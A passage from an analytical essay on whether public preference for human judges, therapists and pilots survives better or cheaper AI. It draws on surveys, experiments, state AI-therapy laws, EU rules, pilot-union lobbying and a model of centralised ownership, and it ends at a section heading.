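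Dana spends the same time in prison whether a judge or a program sentences her, but there are real differences that her file wouldn't show. If a judge sentences her, a person bound by the same burglary law as Dana has considered what she did and condemned her for it. The judge also had to look at her while doing so, and could have been merciful. If a program sentences her, nobody has formed any view of her unless an official reviews the case.

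Dana might prefer the program anyway, perhaps because she is ashamed and doesn't want a stranger to lecture her. Scanlon's reasons favour letting her choose, since they concern what the choice is worth to her. But the owner of the jewellery and the rest of the public also have a stake in whether somebody condemns the burglary, and Dana can't give up their claim for them. So the arguments for human decisions can conflict when the person being sentenced wants the machine.

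Human judges and a program can also be equally accurate but treat people differently. If a group of burglars all deserve 18 months, and half of the judges give 15 months while the other half give 21, the judges are off by three months on average. A program that gives everyone 21 months is off by the same amount. The program removes the differences between courtrooms, but it does so by giving every burglar a sentence that is too long.

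A legislature that noticed the program's error could shorten every future term with one correction, which it could never do with a few hundred judges. But whoever controls the program could also lengthen every term with one change. And a different program might give 21 months to burglars from poor districts and 15 to the rest. It would be exactly as accurate as the judges, whose sentences vary by chance, but it would be worse because burglars from poor districts would always get the longer terms.

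The court could instead show the program's figure to a judge, who then hears Dana and decides for herself. If the judge has the time and courage to depart from the figure, Dana gets most of what she is owed under the arguments from blame, role reversal and dignity, and probably a more consistent sentence. But if the judge simply approves the figure, the program is still effectively deciding Dana's sentence.

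The program might improve until its sentences were off by a week on average, while the judge's were still off by three months. None of the arguments for a human judge establishes how much extra time in prison recognition is worth. If Dana served a few extra days because a judge sentenced her, it would be reasonable to say that a proper human judgment was worth it, but it would be hard to tell her that she was serving an extra year for the sake of her dignity.

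## Does the preference survive a better or cheaper machine?

For most jobs, people say they would accept a machine that did the work better and more cheaply, but they say they would still refuse one for a small group of jobs that includes therapists and at least some judges. Where machines have taken over, people have often got used to them, but those machines mostly transport people or measure things, and none of them punishes or comforts anyone.

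### 940 jobs, rated twice

Most surveys ask about AI as it is now, so someone who says no may mean "not yet" or "never". Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two in *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

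Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) describe the method in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a university seminar presentation. Each person read the official titles and descriptions of ten occupations and said, for each one, whether AI with its current abilities should help workers with the core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again for an imagined AI that outperformed humans at the core tasks and cost much less.

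Full automation had majority support in 30% of the occupations with current AI and in 58% with the better, cheaper AI. The same people rated the same jobs both times, so differences between respondents can't explain the rise. But people who are asked the same question again about a more impressive machine may infer that their answer should change. The imagined AI was also better and cheaper at once, so the survey can't show whether quality or price persuaded people.

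Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong in itself, however well it works. Respondents rated how far they agreed with seven statements, including one that machines should never do the job, whatever progress AI makes, and one about feeling betrayed on finding out that AI was doing it. The average gave each occupation a score from 1 to 7. Friis and Riley counted an occupation as repugnant to automate only if its whole confidence interval, the range of plausible averages, lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met that test.

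Roughly 30% of occupations fall in between. Most respondents would not hand these jobs to a better and cheaper AI, but they didn't clearly find the idea repugnant. Some may have wanted to protect the people who do the work, or may have doubted that AI could be both better and cheaper. The 12% figure therefore understates how many jobs people want to keep human, at least for now.

The number of jobs classed as off limits also depends on the size of the survey. On average, about 25 people rated each occupation. That is enough to estimate a total across 940 jobs, but it makes the interval for any one job wide and more likely to include the midpoint. A bigger survey would probably have classed more jobs as off limits, and more as jobs people don't mind automating.

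### Where judges, therapists and pilots fall

A blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), reproduces ten of the scores.

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
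| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

The left-hand columns include three of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples: therapists, players and a kind of judge. The five are too close to rank with about 25 raters each, but all are far above the midpoint.

Administrative law judges settle disputes between people and government agencies, for instance over a disability payment, and don't sentence anyone. People object strongly to an AI making even these decisions, which express little blame, so they would probably object at least as much to an AI that sent people to prison.

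Pilots are not among the ten. The Kingston survey suggests that flying is one of the jobs people would give up to machines, because respondents became much more willing to consider a pilotless flight when the researchers mentioned a better safety record.

Skill doesn't seem to protect a job. Biostatisticians need years of training but score almost as low as switchboard operators. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says the protected jobs share caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. It also reports that people object to AI working as school psychologists and fraud examiners, even though it could do much of the work. They would already accept machines as cashiers and conveyor operators, jobs that AI can't yet do as well.

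The institute overstates the public's response to AI clergy and therapists when it calls it "complete rejection". An average of 5.6 out of 7 means that most people lean clearly towards refusal, but a minority may not mind, like the people who told YouGov they would be comfortable with an AI therapist. That minority could still provide enough customers to sustain a large business.

Asking about whole occupations is also crude, since a judge schedules hearings and looks up precedents as well as passing sentence. Downes and colleagues found that academics and communications professionals would use AI for some parts of their work but not others. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write it, because the lecture would then no longer be the academic's own contribution. Someone who calls an AI judge repugnant might likewise let a program work out the range of sentences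 the law allows.

### A better machine and a human too

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 randomly chosen US adults. If an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would want to rely on AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI, but someone who fully trusted the AI could give the same answer. Respondents were told that AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than a human and AI working together. If a radiologist sometimes catches a tumour that the program misses, it makes sense to want both. Most respondents also weren't rejecting AI, since 84% wanted it to take part.

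The question also left out what happens when the radiologist and the AI disagree. One patient might want the radiologist to have the final say, which would sometimes mean overruling the more accurate reader. Another might want the AI's reading to stand unless the radiologist finds an obvious error. Both would answer "a combination", though they disagree about whether the radiologist or the AI should be in control.

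The 14% who wanted only a human come closest to refusing on principle. But some of them may not have accepted the premise, since 27% of the same sample said they could hardly ever trust information from AI.

When people in Bigman and Gray's study had to choose between a doctor and a much more accurate computer, most chose the computer. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose both without paying extra. If a second reading added $200 to the bill, some of the 81% who wanted both would presumably go without it.

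### What people would trade a human for

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch attached prices to the choice. They surveyed 3,971 Americans on MTurk before ChatGPT existed. Each respondent imagined a decision about whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, have to pay a traffic fine, get a bank loan or join a clinical trial of a promising treatment. The survey software randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described both, and let them switch.

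The descriptions varied how often each decision-maker made mistakes, how fast it was and what the respondent stood to gain or lose. In some versions of the traffic case, for instance, the fine was $250 whoever decided, while in others it was $200 from the algorithm and $300 from the human.

When the human and the algorithm had the same price and speed, and their accuracy was unknown, 65% chose the human. Advantages in price or speed soon outweighed this preference. The table shows the share who chose the algorithm, averaged across accuracy levels.

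| | Same speed as the human | Faster than the human |
|---|---|---|
| Same price or benefit | 38% | 47% |
| Better price or benefit | 57% | 66% |

Accuracy also mattered. When one decision-maker made few errors and the other made many, at least 74% chose the more accurate one. But money led some people to choose the less accurate one. When the algorithm made many errors and the human made few, 17% chose the algorithm at equal prices, and 34% chose it when it offered better terms.

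People were more likely to choose a human when the case was about wrongdoing. Only 44% chose the algorithm for the traffic fine, compared with 58% for the bank loan. Bambauer and Risch explain the general pattern by the size of the stakes, but the loan doesn't fit that explanation well, because a loan usually matters more to someone's life than a $250 fine. They suggest that people may have seen the loan decision as less subjective. Perhaps it also matters that a traffic court has to listen to an excuse, while a bank mostly has to estimate a risk.

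The survey left out criminal sentencing, where Bambauer and Risch thought deeper moral commitments might apply. But a pilot version included a decision about guilt in a criminal case, and people's preference for a human was not detectably stronger there than for the traffic fine.

Respondents' choices also depended on whether they were first assigned a human or an algorithm. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those assigned an algorithm kept it, but only 28% of those assigned a human switched to an algorithm. Part of the apparent preference for human decisions may therefore be a preference for whatever is already in place, which would favour machines once they became the usual arrangement.

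The survey's prices were hypothetical, but it led to one small, real dispute. The software withheld payment from respondents who failed an attention check, and more than twenty of them wrote to the researchers to ask that a human overrule it. They had nothing to lose by appealing, and the respondents who were paid had no reason to complain. Still, the dispute shows how someone can be happy with an algorithm until it decides against them.

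*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports Riley's warning that in some industries customers can value a product less when it is cheaper and faster. Sympathy may be one such product, if people value it partly for the effort behind it.

### Choosing the algorithm without being happier

In a redistribution experiment by Chugunova and Luhan, most participants chose an algorithm over a person as the decision-maker, though the algorithm was neither cheaper nor faster. The 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens worth real money through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. They were then paired, and either another person or the algorithm decided how to divide each pair's tokens.

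The human was a stranger who had no stake in the result and was told to be fair. The algorithm used a survey of 506 people who had said how they would divide the tokens. If 76% of them would have left a certain split unchanged, the algorithm had a 76% chance of leaving it unchanged. Players chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. That share barely changed when they knew that the human could see which of two paintings each player preferred, and so might favour the player with the same taste.

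Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. They may have hoped that a person would recognise that they deserved their higher earnings, although the experiment provided little evidence that players chose according to their own ideas of fairness.

The 2022 version of the paper reports that players judged human and algorithmic decisions equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's. The published version calls the difference in satisfaction slight. Players strongly disliked incoherent decisions, which fit no common principle of fairness, and the algorithm made more of them (13% of its splits, against 3% of the humans'). But players were a little happier with human decisions even after the researchers allowed for this.

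Most of these players didn't choose a human, even though they could have had one for free. This doesn't show that people like machines to make moral choices, because the algorithm passed on the judgments of several hundred people. A player could reasonably see the choice as one between a crowd and a single stranger.

In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews experiments, mostly from 2020 onwards, in which participants' choices have real consequences. He finds neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general liking for them. People sometimes avoid a helpful AI because they can't see how it works, want to stay in control or distrust the institution behind it, but in other settings they follow a bad one. He also warns against treating every refusal as a mistake, since some people refuse out of concern for dignity or their own agency. He adds that laboratory experiments are good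 for identifying what influences people but less reliable for predicting how they behave elsewhere.

Resistance may not fade steadily as machines improve. Irlenbusch cites earlier research in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Even a program that sentences more consistently than any judge will make errors, and newspapers will report them.

### Opposition that ignores results

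If some people oppose AI on moral grounds, better results shouldn't change their minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) looked for such people by asking representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed it outright.

An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI in law gave answers that suggest a moral conviction, as did most opponents of AI art and of AI companions. They said they would still object if the consequences were good, objected to a little AI as much as to a lot, and thought it would be wrong everywhere.

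To check whether these attitudes predicted behaviour, the researchers contacted participants again 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. People whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less. This is the best evidence that some people act on their opposition, because they gave up a benefit. But it is a correlation, and those who moralise about AI may also have expected its answers to be wrong.

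People with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. If this is common, surveys that ask for reasons will make resistance seem to depend more on performance than it does. Most of the Kingston passengers are less likely to have had such moral objections, because a better safety record wouldn't win over a committed moral opponent.

People who objected more to one use of AI tended to object more to others, as if their objections came from one general moral attitude. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that objections to AI differed enormously between clergy and file clerk jobs. Nearly everyone may object more to an AI priest than to an AI clerk, while some people object more than others to both.

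In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) had 589 Americans judge 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability together predicted 91% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Better engineering can lower the risk and raise the benefit, but it does much less to make a use seem natural, and it can't make a company honest about whether a person or an AI wrote a message of sympathy.

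### When the machine arrives

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a better machine, and they give up nothing by refusing it. Nobody in Friis and Riley's survey had to pay a therapist's fee or wait three months for an appointment. Respondents also can't know what they would think after living with such machines for ten years, or what their children will think.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), a planned experiment registered in May, addresses part of this problem. About 1,500 US adults will state how much cheaper, more accurate or more even-handed an AI judge or autonomous weapon would have to be before they supported it. Some will consider a system with human oversight and others one without. The study also includes a donation task with real money. Refusing at every level would be closer to a principled objection than naming a threshold,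 however high, because anyone who names one is willing to accept a machine that meets it.

A technology can spread without people approving of it. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

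Lifts are the classic case of people getting used to a machine. Passengers could work some lifts with a button before the First World War, but big office buildings employed operators until the middle of the century. Owners saw how much they depended on these operators and other building staff when they went on strike in New York in September 1945. Over the following decades, owners replaced nearly all the operators with automatic controls.

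Lift operators lasted so long partly because passengers were nervous. Until about 1950, operators were also better at the job, because automatic controls handled a bank of busy lifts poorly at rush hour. Building owners, not tenants, chose the automatic lifts, and a clerk on the twentieth floor who disliked them had no practical alternative. The history therefore shows that people can stop minding a machine, but not that they would have chosen it.

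Robotaxis are a better test because a passenger can usually choose a human driver instead. Most adults in Pew's 2026 survey said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Yet Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was already providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Its average fare in San Francisco that spring was higher than Uber's or Lyft's, so many riders were paying extra to travel without a driver.

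These riders show that a machine can win many customers while most of the public remains uneasy. But like the passengers on EHang's pilotless flights, they chose to ride, so their rides aren't evidence that uneasy people have changed their minds. Some may even have valued having no human there, because they didn't want to make conversation or felt safer alone.

Since the 2026 season, human umpires in Major League Baseball have still called every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and a camera system then settles it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. The league had also tested a version in the minor leagues in which the camera system called every pitch, but more fans preferred the challenges.

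In baseball's challenge system, the umpire makes the routine calls and the machine has the final say on disputed ones, which is the reverse of the hybrid people usually ask for. Fans may like it because it corrects the worst mistakes and keeps the umpire, or because a challenge is exciting to watch. Calling a pitch is a matter of measurement, so the example is weak evidence about who should decide how much blame a burglar deserves.

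Tennis suggests such an arrangement may not last. In 2006 the US Open began letting players challenge line calls, while human line judges still made the first call. It later replaced those judges with an automatic system, and Wimbledon did the same in 2025. The players are still human in both sports, which fits the high repugnance score for athletes. Spectators seem to want human competitors but care much less whether a person decides where the ball landed.

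## How does a preference become a limit?

A preference for human decision-makers has no effect until somebody acts on it. Customers can switch providers, and voters can press for a law. Professions can defend the licences that keep others out of their work, and institutions can hold back from automating because they fear people will stop accepting their decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect preferences to matter "even without mandates", but where people can't switch providers, preferences mostly have to work through new mandates or the preservation of existing ones.

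### Customers who leave

Suppose a therapy clinic has 100 clients and makes a profit of $40 on each, or $4,000 in total. Replacing its therapists with AI would save $15 a client, but 30 clients would leave. The clinic would then make $55 on each of the remaining 70, or $3,850, so it keeps the therapists. If AI saved $20 a client, the clinic would make $4,200 from those 70 and would replace the therapists.

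Automating everything loses money if the share of clients who leave is larger than the saving per client divided by the new margin per client. If the saving is $15, the threshold is 15/55, or 27%, so losing 30 of 100 clients makes full automation unprofitable. If the saving is $20, the threshold rises to 20/60, or 33%, and losing 30 is no longer enough. If AI saved $40 a client, the threshold would be half of all clients. Committed objectors can therefore lose their influence as machines get cheaper, even if none change their minds.

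The clinic could also offer both services, with AI for the 70 who accept it and therapists for the 30 who don't.

| What the clinic offers | Profit if AI saves $15 a client | Profit if AI saves $20 a client |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists only | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| AI only (30 clients leave) | $3,850 | $4,200 |
| AI for 70, therapists for 30 | $5,050 | $5,400 |

Offering both human and AI therapy is the most profitable choice at either saving, so the preference protects only clients who hold it strongly enough to change clinics. Those who would rather see a human but would stay anyway get the AI. Human therapy is fairly secure for the 30 who would leave, because they bring in $1,200 that the clinic would otherwise lose, however much AI saves on everyone else. The clinic would drop its therapists only if running a second service added more than $1,200 in overheads, or if a low price for AI led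 enough of the 30 to switch.

All this assumes that clients can leave. Someone who dislikes how her health plan sorts patients may have to change insurers to avoid it, and her employer may have chosen the insurer.

Everyone on a flight shares one cockpit, so if the same figures applied to a plane with 100 passengers, the airline couldn't provide a pilot for only the 30 who wouldn't fly without one. At a saving of $15, the airline keeps the pilot for everyone, including the 70 who would have flown without him. At $20, it removes him, and the 30 have to find another flight. A minority can therefore keep a pilot on the plane for everyone until the saving grows large enough. On a busy route, an airline could run some flights with pilots and some without, much like the clinic with two services, but it couldn't do this in a town with one flight a day.

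Defendants can't take their cases to a competing court, so a state that cared only about money would automate sentencing for any saving, however much defendants objected. Companies have more choice in their disputes, since they can agree in a contract to use a human arbitrator. People who want human judges in sentencing have to rely on politics or on the court's concern for its own reputation.

### Votes, licences and reputations

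A law can require a human for everyone, including people who would prefer a machine. American politicians have been open to such laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) finds growing support from both parties for laws on AI in mental health and professional licensing.

But hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on their position on AI therapy, so legislators have to guess what voters want. They also respond to news stories about harm and to the people who come to hearings. Members of the affected profession are likely to come, since a therapist who might lose her job has a stronger reason to attend than a client who might save a few dollars.

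Professions also start with an advantage, because licensing rules often forbid unlicensed people to do the work and regulators can apply those rules to machines. Texas and Pennsylvania have acted against companies offering mental health chatbots under decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules, according to Quartz (2026). Neither state had passed a law on AI therapy.

An institution may keep a human in charge before people leave or legislators act. For instance, a chief judge might turn down an accurate sentencing program because she expects an outcry. This is the hardest of the four routes to document, because courts seldom announce that they decided against buying software. Baseball's choice of the challenge system, which fans preferred to full automation, is a milder example.

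Fear of a bad reaction doesn't always keep a human in control, though. A court could try to make its program more acceptable by adding hearings and explanations, which raised an algorithm's fairness ratings in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It could also introduce the program without publicizing it.

### The therapy laws

Illinois adopted one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may produce a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it, but it may also handle scheduling, billing and notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

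The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. It therefore probably doesn't cover most general-purpose chatbots, since their makers don't sell them as therapists, and someone in Chicago can still describe a panic attack to one. The law restricts what clinics and companies may offer as therapy much more than it restricts where people can seek help.

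In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), IDFPR, the state's licensing department, lists protecting patients and "protecting the jobs" of qualified providers as aims of the law. It cites a news report about a chatbot that recommended a small dose of methamphetamine to a fictional former addict. The department and legislators worked on the bill with the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose legislative director called the result a win for "public protection and professional integrity". Both chambers passed the bill unanimously.

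Most Americans are uncomfortable with AI therapists, so the public, the profession and the safety argument all favoured a law, and the vote can't show which mattered most. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Act's restrictions cover a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist, because its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Patients' preferences alone wouldn't have produced this exemption, since a patient who wants a human has the same reason to want one in either office, but that doesn't prove that doctors lobbied for it.

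By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots in some form (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Illinois and Nevada acted in the same year, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed in 2026. The bans rest largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*). They vary in strength. Vermont's forbids AI systems from delivering mental health services independently, while Tennessee's forbids developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified professional. Rhode Island's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

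Other states have been more permissive. Utah lets chatbots provide therapy if they tell users that they aren't human, among other conditions. California's legislature passed SB 903. *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, August 2026) described the bill as banning the advertising of chatbots as therapy and adding rules for AI in formal health care. The governor vetoed it, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

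Better chatbots would address only some of the reasons that sponsors of similar bills have given. In Pluribus News' *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots* (2025), Virginia delegate Michelle Maldonado pointed to the suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots not designed for therapy. Christine Cockley, a state representative in Ohio, wanted to protect "the human connection at the heart of therapy". A trial showing that chatbots were safe might satisfy Maldonado, but it wouldn't address Cockley's concern.

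Pluribus News also quotes a critic, Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who thinks the Illinois law prevents the gradual, responsible use that could build public trust. If he is right, a ban helps preserve the preference behind it, because people get fewer chances to find out whether they would come to like the alternative. Continued support for the ban would then be weak evidence that the preference is deep. The ban could still be justified, since the chatbots might have harmed some of the people who tried them.

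### Courts and the European rules

Virginia's law on criminal justice is shorter and allows more use of AI. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about pre-trial detention, prosecution, guilt, sentencing, probation and parole. AI tools may still offer recommendations and predictions, which people can challenge wherever the law already allows it. The section was in force in June 2026.

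The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, also gave both kinds of reason. WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) quotes him as saying that these tools often have biases and lack transparency, which engineers might fix. He added that human judgement "must remain central" when someone's liberty is at stake, a reason that would still apply if the tools improved. In WMRA's *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?* (2025), he described the bill as a simple guarantee of human intervention.

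No profession stood to gain much from this law, since Virginia's judges were not at risk of being replaced by software. About half of the Rutgers respondents wanted AI kept out of parole altogether. The law doesn't go that far, but it matches the more widely shared view that AI shouldn't have the final say. Of these laws, it is therefore the most likely to have followed public preference, though Hayes's stated concerns about bias and transparency explain it at least as well.

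Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to avoid decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask a human to step in and can contest the result.

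Under Article 22, someone who prefers the machine can consent to it, which makes the rule a little like the clinic that offers both services. The Illinois Act gives clients no such choice, at least for anything a company sells as therapy.

An EU directive from 1995 already contained a right similar to Article 22, so the article isn't a response to current opinion about AI. It doesn't protect any particular profession, and its main defenders today are privacy and civil rights groups, such as the European digital rights network EDRi. EDRi (2026) describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises a European Commission proposal to rewrite it. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package on October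 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The final text has yet to be negotiated (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output or stopping the system. High-risk systems include tools that help judges interpret facts and apply the law.

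This duty was to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. It also requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the high-risk requirements into account.

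European lawmakers justified the Act as a protection for safety and fundamental rights, and the Council presents the duty's delay as simplification. Large majorities may want a human to have the final say, but that didn't prevent the delay. A broad public preference can lose a dispute over technical deadlines if few people know the dispute is happening.

### How pilots defended the second seat

American regulations require at least two pilots on airline flights, a rule far older than the current debate about AI. Pilots' unions therefore only had to stop anyone from relaxing that rule, rather than win a new law. Their campaign is unusually well documented, though mostly by the unions.

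*RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article for the pilots' union ALPA, describes the union's campaign against smaller crews. ALPA and its European and international counterparts launched the campaign, "Safety Starts with 2", in June 2023. At ALPA's most recent legislative summit, 175 pilots met politicians in Washington. Francis says this lobbying led 190 members of the House of Representatives to sign letters to the Department of Transportation, and a bipartisan group of 35 senators sent a similar one. The House members asked the department to defend the two-pilot standard at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets global aviation standards.

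ALPA also opposed federal budget provisions that it thought could lead to smaller crews, and obtained budget language against spending federal money to promote such crews on airline flights. When ICAO's member countries met, the supporters of smaller crews put forward no proposal. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, said this was because the pilots were too well prepared. He recalled talk in 2023 of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026.

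The unions may be taking too much credit. EASA's study couldn't show that one pilot at the controls was as safe as two, so manufacturers would have had a weak case at ICAO even if no pilot had attended.

The safety evidence probably explains most of what happened in Europe. In Congress, the unions seem to have mattered more, because 190 representatives probably wouldn't have written about crew sizes at ICAO unless someone had asked them to. A regulator that later wanted to approve smaller crews would face opposition from those politicians as well as the technical questions.

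Passengers' opinions played a supporting role. Unions commissioned and publicised polls showing that people feel less safe with fewer pilots, though most respondents in the Australian poll hadn't heard of the proposals. The unions were using a real preference rather than responding to a public demand.

Money mattered to both sides, because an airline that flew with one pilot would save a salary that another pilot would lose. ALPA's first vice president, Wendy Morse, said that Airbus wanted one pilot in the cockpit "because it would cost less money", according to AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished*. A union lawyer said that Airbus presents the change as a way to reduce fatigue in other parts of the world. The union replies that those countries should have better rest rules.

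Morse considers the push for smaller crews "paused and not over", so a better cockpit may one day test the unions' motives. Francis writes that ALPA will oppose ideas that leave gaps in safety, security or accountability, which suggests it might accept one that left no gaps. But he ends by promising opposition to smaller crews "in all forms, in all venues". If a good safety record won passengers over, as the Kingston survey suggests it could, and the unions still objected, the two-pilot rule could outlast the public preference that helped defend it.

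### What people can't see

Customers can't refuse a machine they don't know about. Suppose the clinic's clients get therapy by text message and can't tell who is writing. If the clinic secretly used AI for all 100 of them, saving $15 on each, nobody would leave and it would make $5,500, or $450 more than by openly offering both services. Hiding the AI would still be more profitable as long as no more than eight of the 30 objectors found out and left. A $10,000 fine would make it unprofitable, but only if a regulator also found out.

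Many US adults already doubt that they have much say over the use of AI in their healthcare. In a survey from June 22 to 28, 2026, reported in Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*, 53% said they have little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses it, 16% said they have some, and 17% said they have a great deal or quite a bit. The rest weren't sure. 63% said they would like more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had.

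People can want a say in whether AI is used in their care without wanting to refuse it. Some of the 63% might use their say to insist on AI, for instance to get a second reading of a scan, and others might only want their doctor to ask. But a patient who feels she has no say is unlikely to put much pressure on her clinic, even if she tells a pollster she prefers human doctors.

Secrecy weakens the political route too, since voters who don't know that courts already use AI have little reason to ask for limits on it. The disclosure rules that most Americans want would make the other routes work better. Existing laws require only some of this disclosure. The Illinois Act requires written notice and consent before a therapist uses AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session. It doesn't explicitly require either for a treatment plan that AI drafts and the therapist approves, so a client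 could insist on a human therapist, get one, and never learn that AI drafted her plan.

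## Does keeping a human keep decisions dispersed?

A preference for human decision-makers disperses power only if those humans can act against the wishes of whoever runs the central system. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal model helps explain when having a human in the job makes a difference, although they don't apply it to preferences.

### How much could she do alone?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, each of whom works with one asset, such as a café or a clinic. The three parties first settle who owns the assets. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know the neighbourhood. Finally, they divide what they earn together. Ownership determines who could earn money without the others, and anyone who could do so gets a larger share and therefore has more reason to put in effort beforehand.

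The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times as much a manager's effort adds when headquarters directs both assets instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that a manager with her own asset could still produce without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 when she and headquarters run only her clinic. The model divides earnings by the Shapley value, so each person's pay depends on what they add to each group they could join. If headquarters owns both clinics, the $60 is multiplied by λ, and the part of her reward that depends on ownership is a sixth of that, or $10λ. If she owns her clinic, that part is a sixth of $60 plus half of the $60α she could produce alone, or $10 + $30α. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work hard if λ > 1 + 3α.

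Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the clinics. If λ > 1 + 3α, the managers do too, so everyone invests more and central ownership is more efficient. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because even if it fails and the managers invest less under central ownership, headquarters' extra investment may still outweigh the loss.

Suppose λ is 1.5 and a client who wants a human might accept either of two people. One is an employee who reads out a central system's advice and could do little without it, so her α is low, say 0.1. The other is a practitioner with her own licence and clients, so her α is higher, say 0.3. With two managers, the employee's threshold is 1.3, which is below λ, so central ownership is more efficient. The practitioner's threshold is 1.9, which is above λ, so local ownership may be better.

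On this reading, a preference for humans helps disperse decisions if it raises α. A therapist can survive outside the chain if her clients would follow her to a new practice, but if they would be content with any human, the chain can replace her and her α stays low. Most surveys about therapy measure whether people want a human at all, so they don't show which kind of client is more common.

Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of every clinic. If it can process only K̄ of N assets, the condition becomes λ > (N/K̄) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)), which gets easier to meet as AI raises K̄. The table gives the threshold for λ.

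| | α | Two clinics | Forty clinics, head office can handle 20 | Forty clinics, head office can handle all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who reads out advice | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Practitioner with her own licence and clients | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Once head office can handle all forty clinics in a chain, the practitioner's independence no longer protects her, because her threshold falls below 1.5. She would need an α of nearly 0.5 for the condition to fail. So a modest attachment to one's own therapist may do little to stop a large chain with good software from taking over.

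The model fits therapists better than judges, who don't own their courts or bargain over the proceeds. It also assumes that the parties choose the most efficient arrangement, and a legislature might not.

### A manager in every shop

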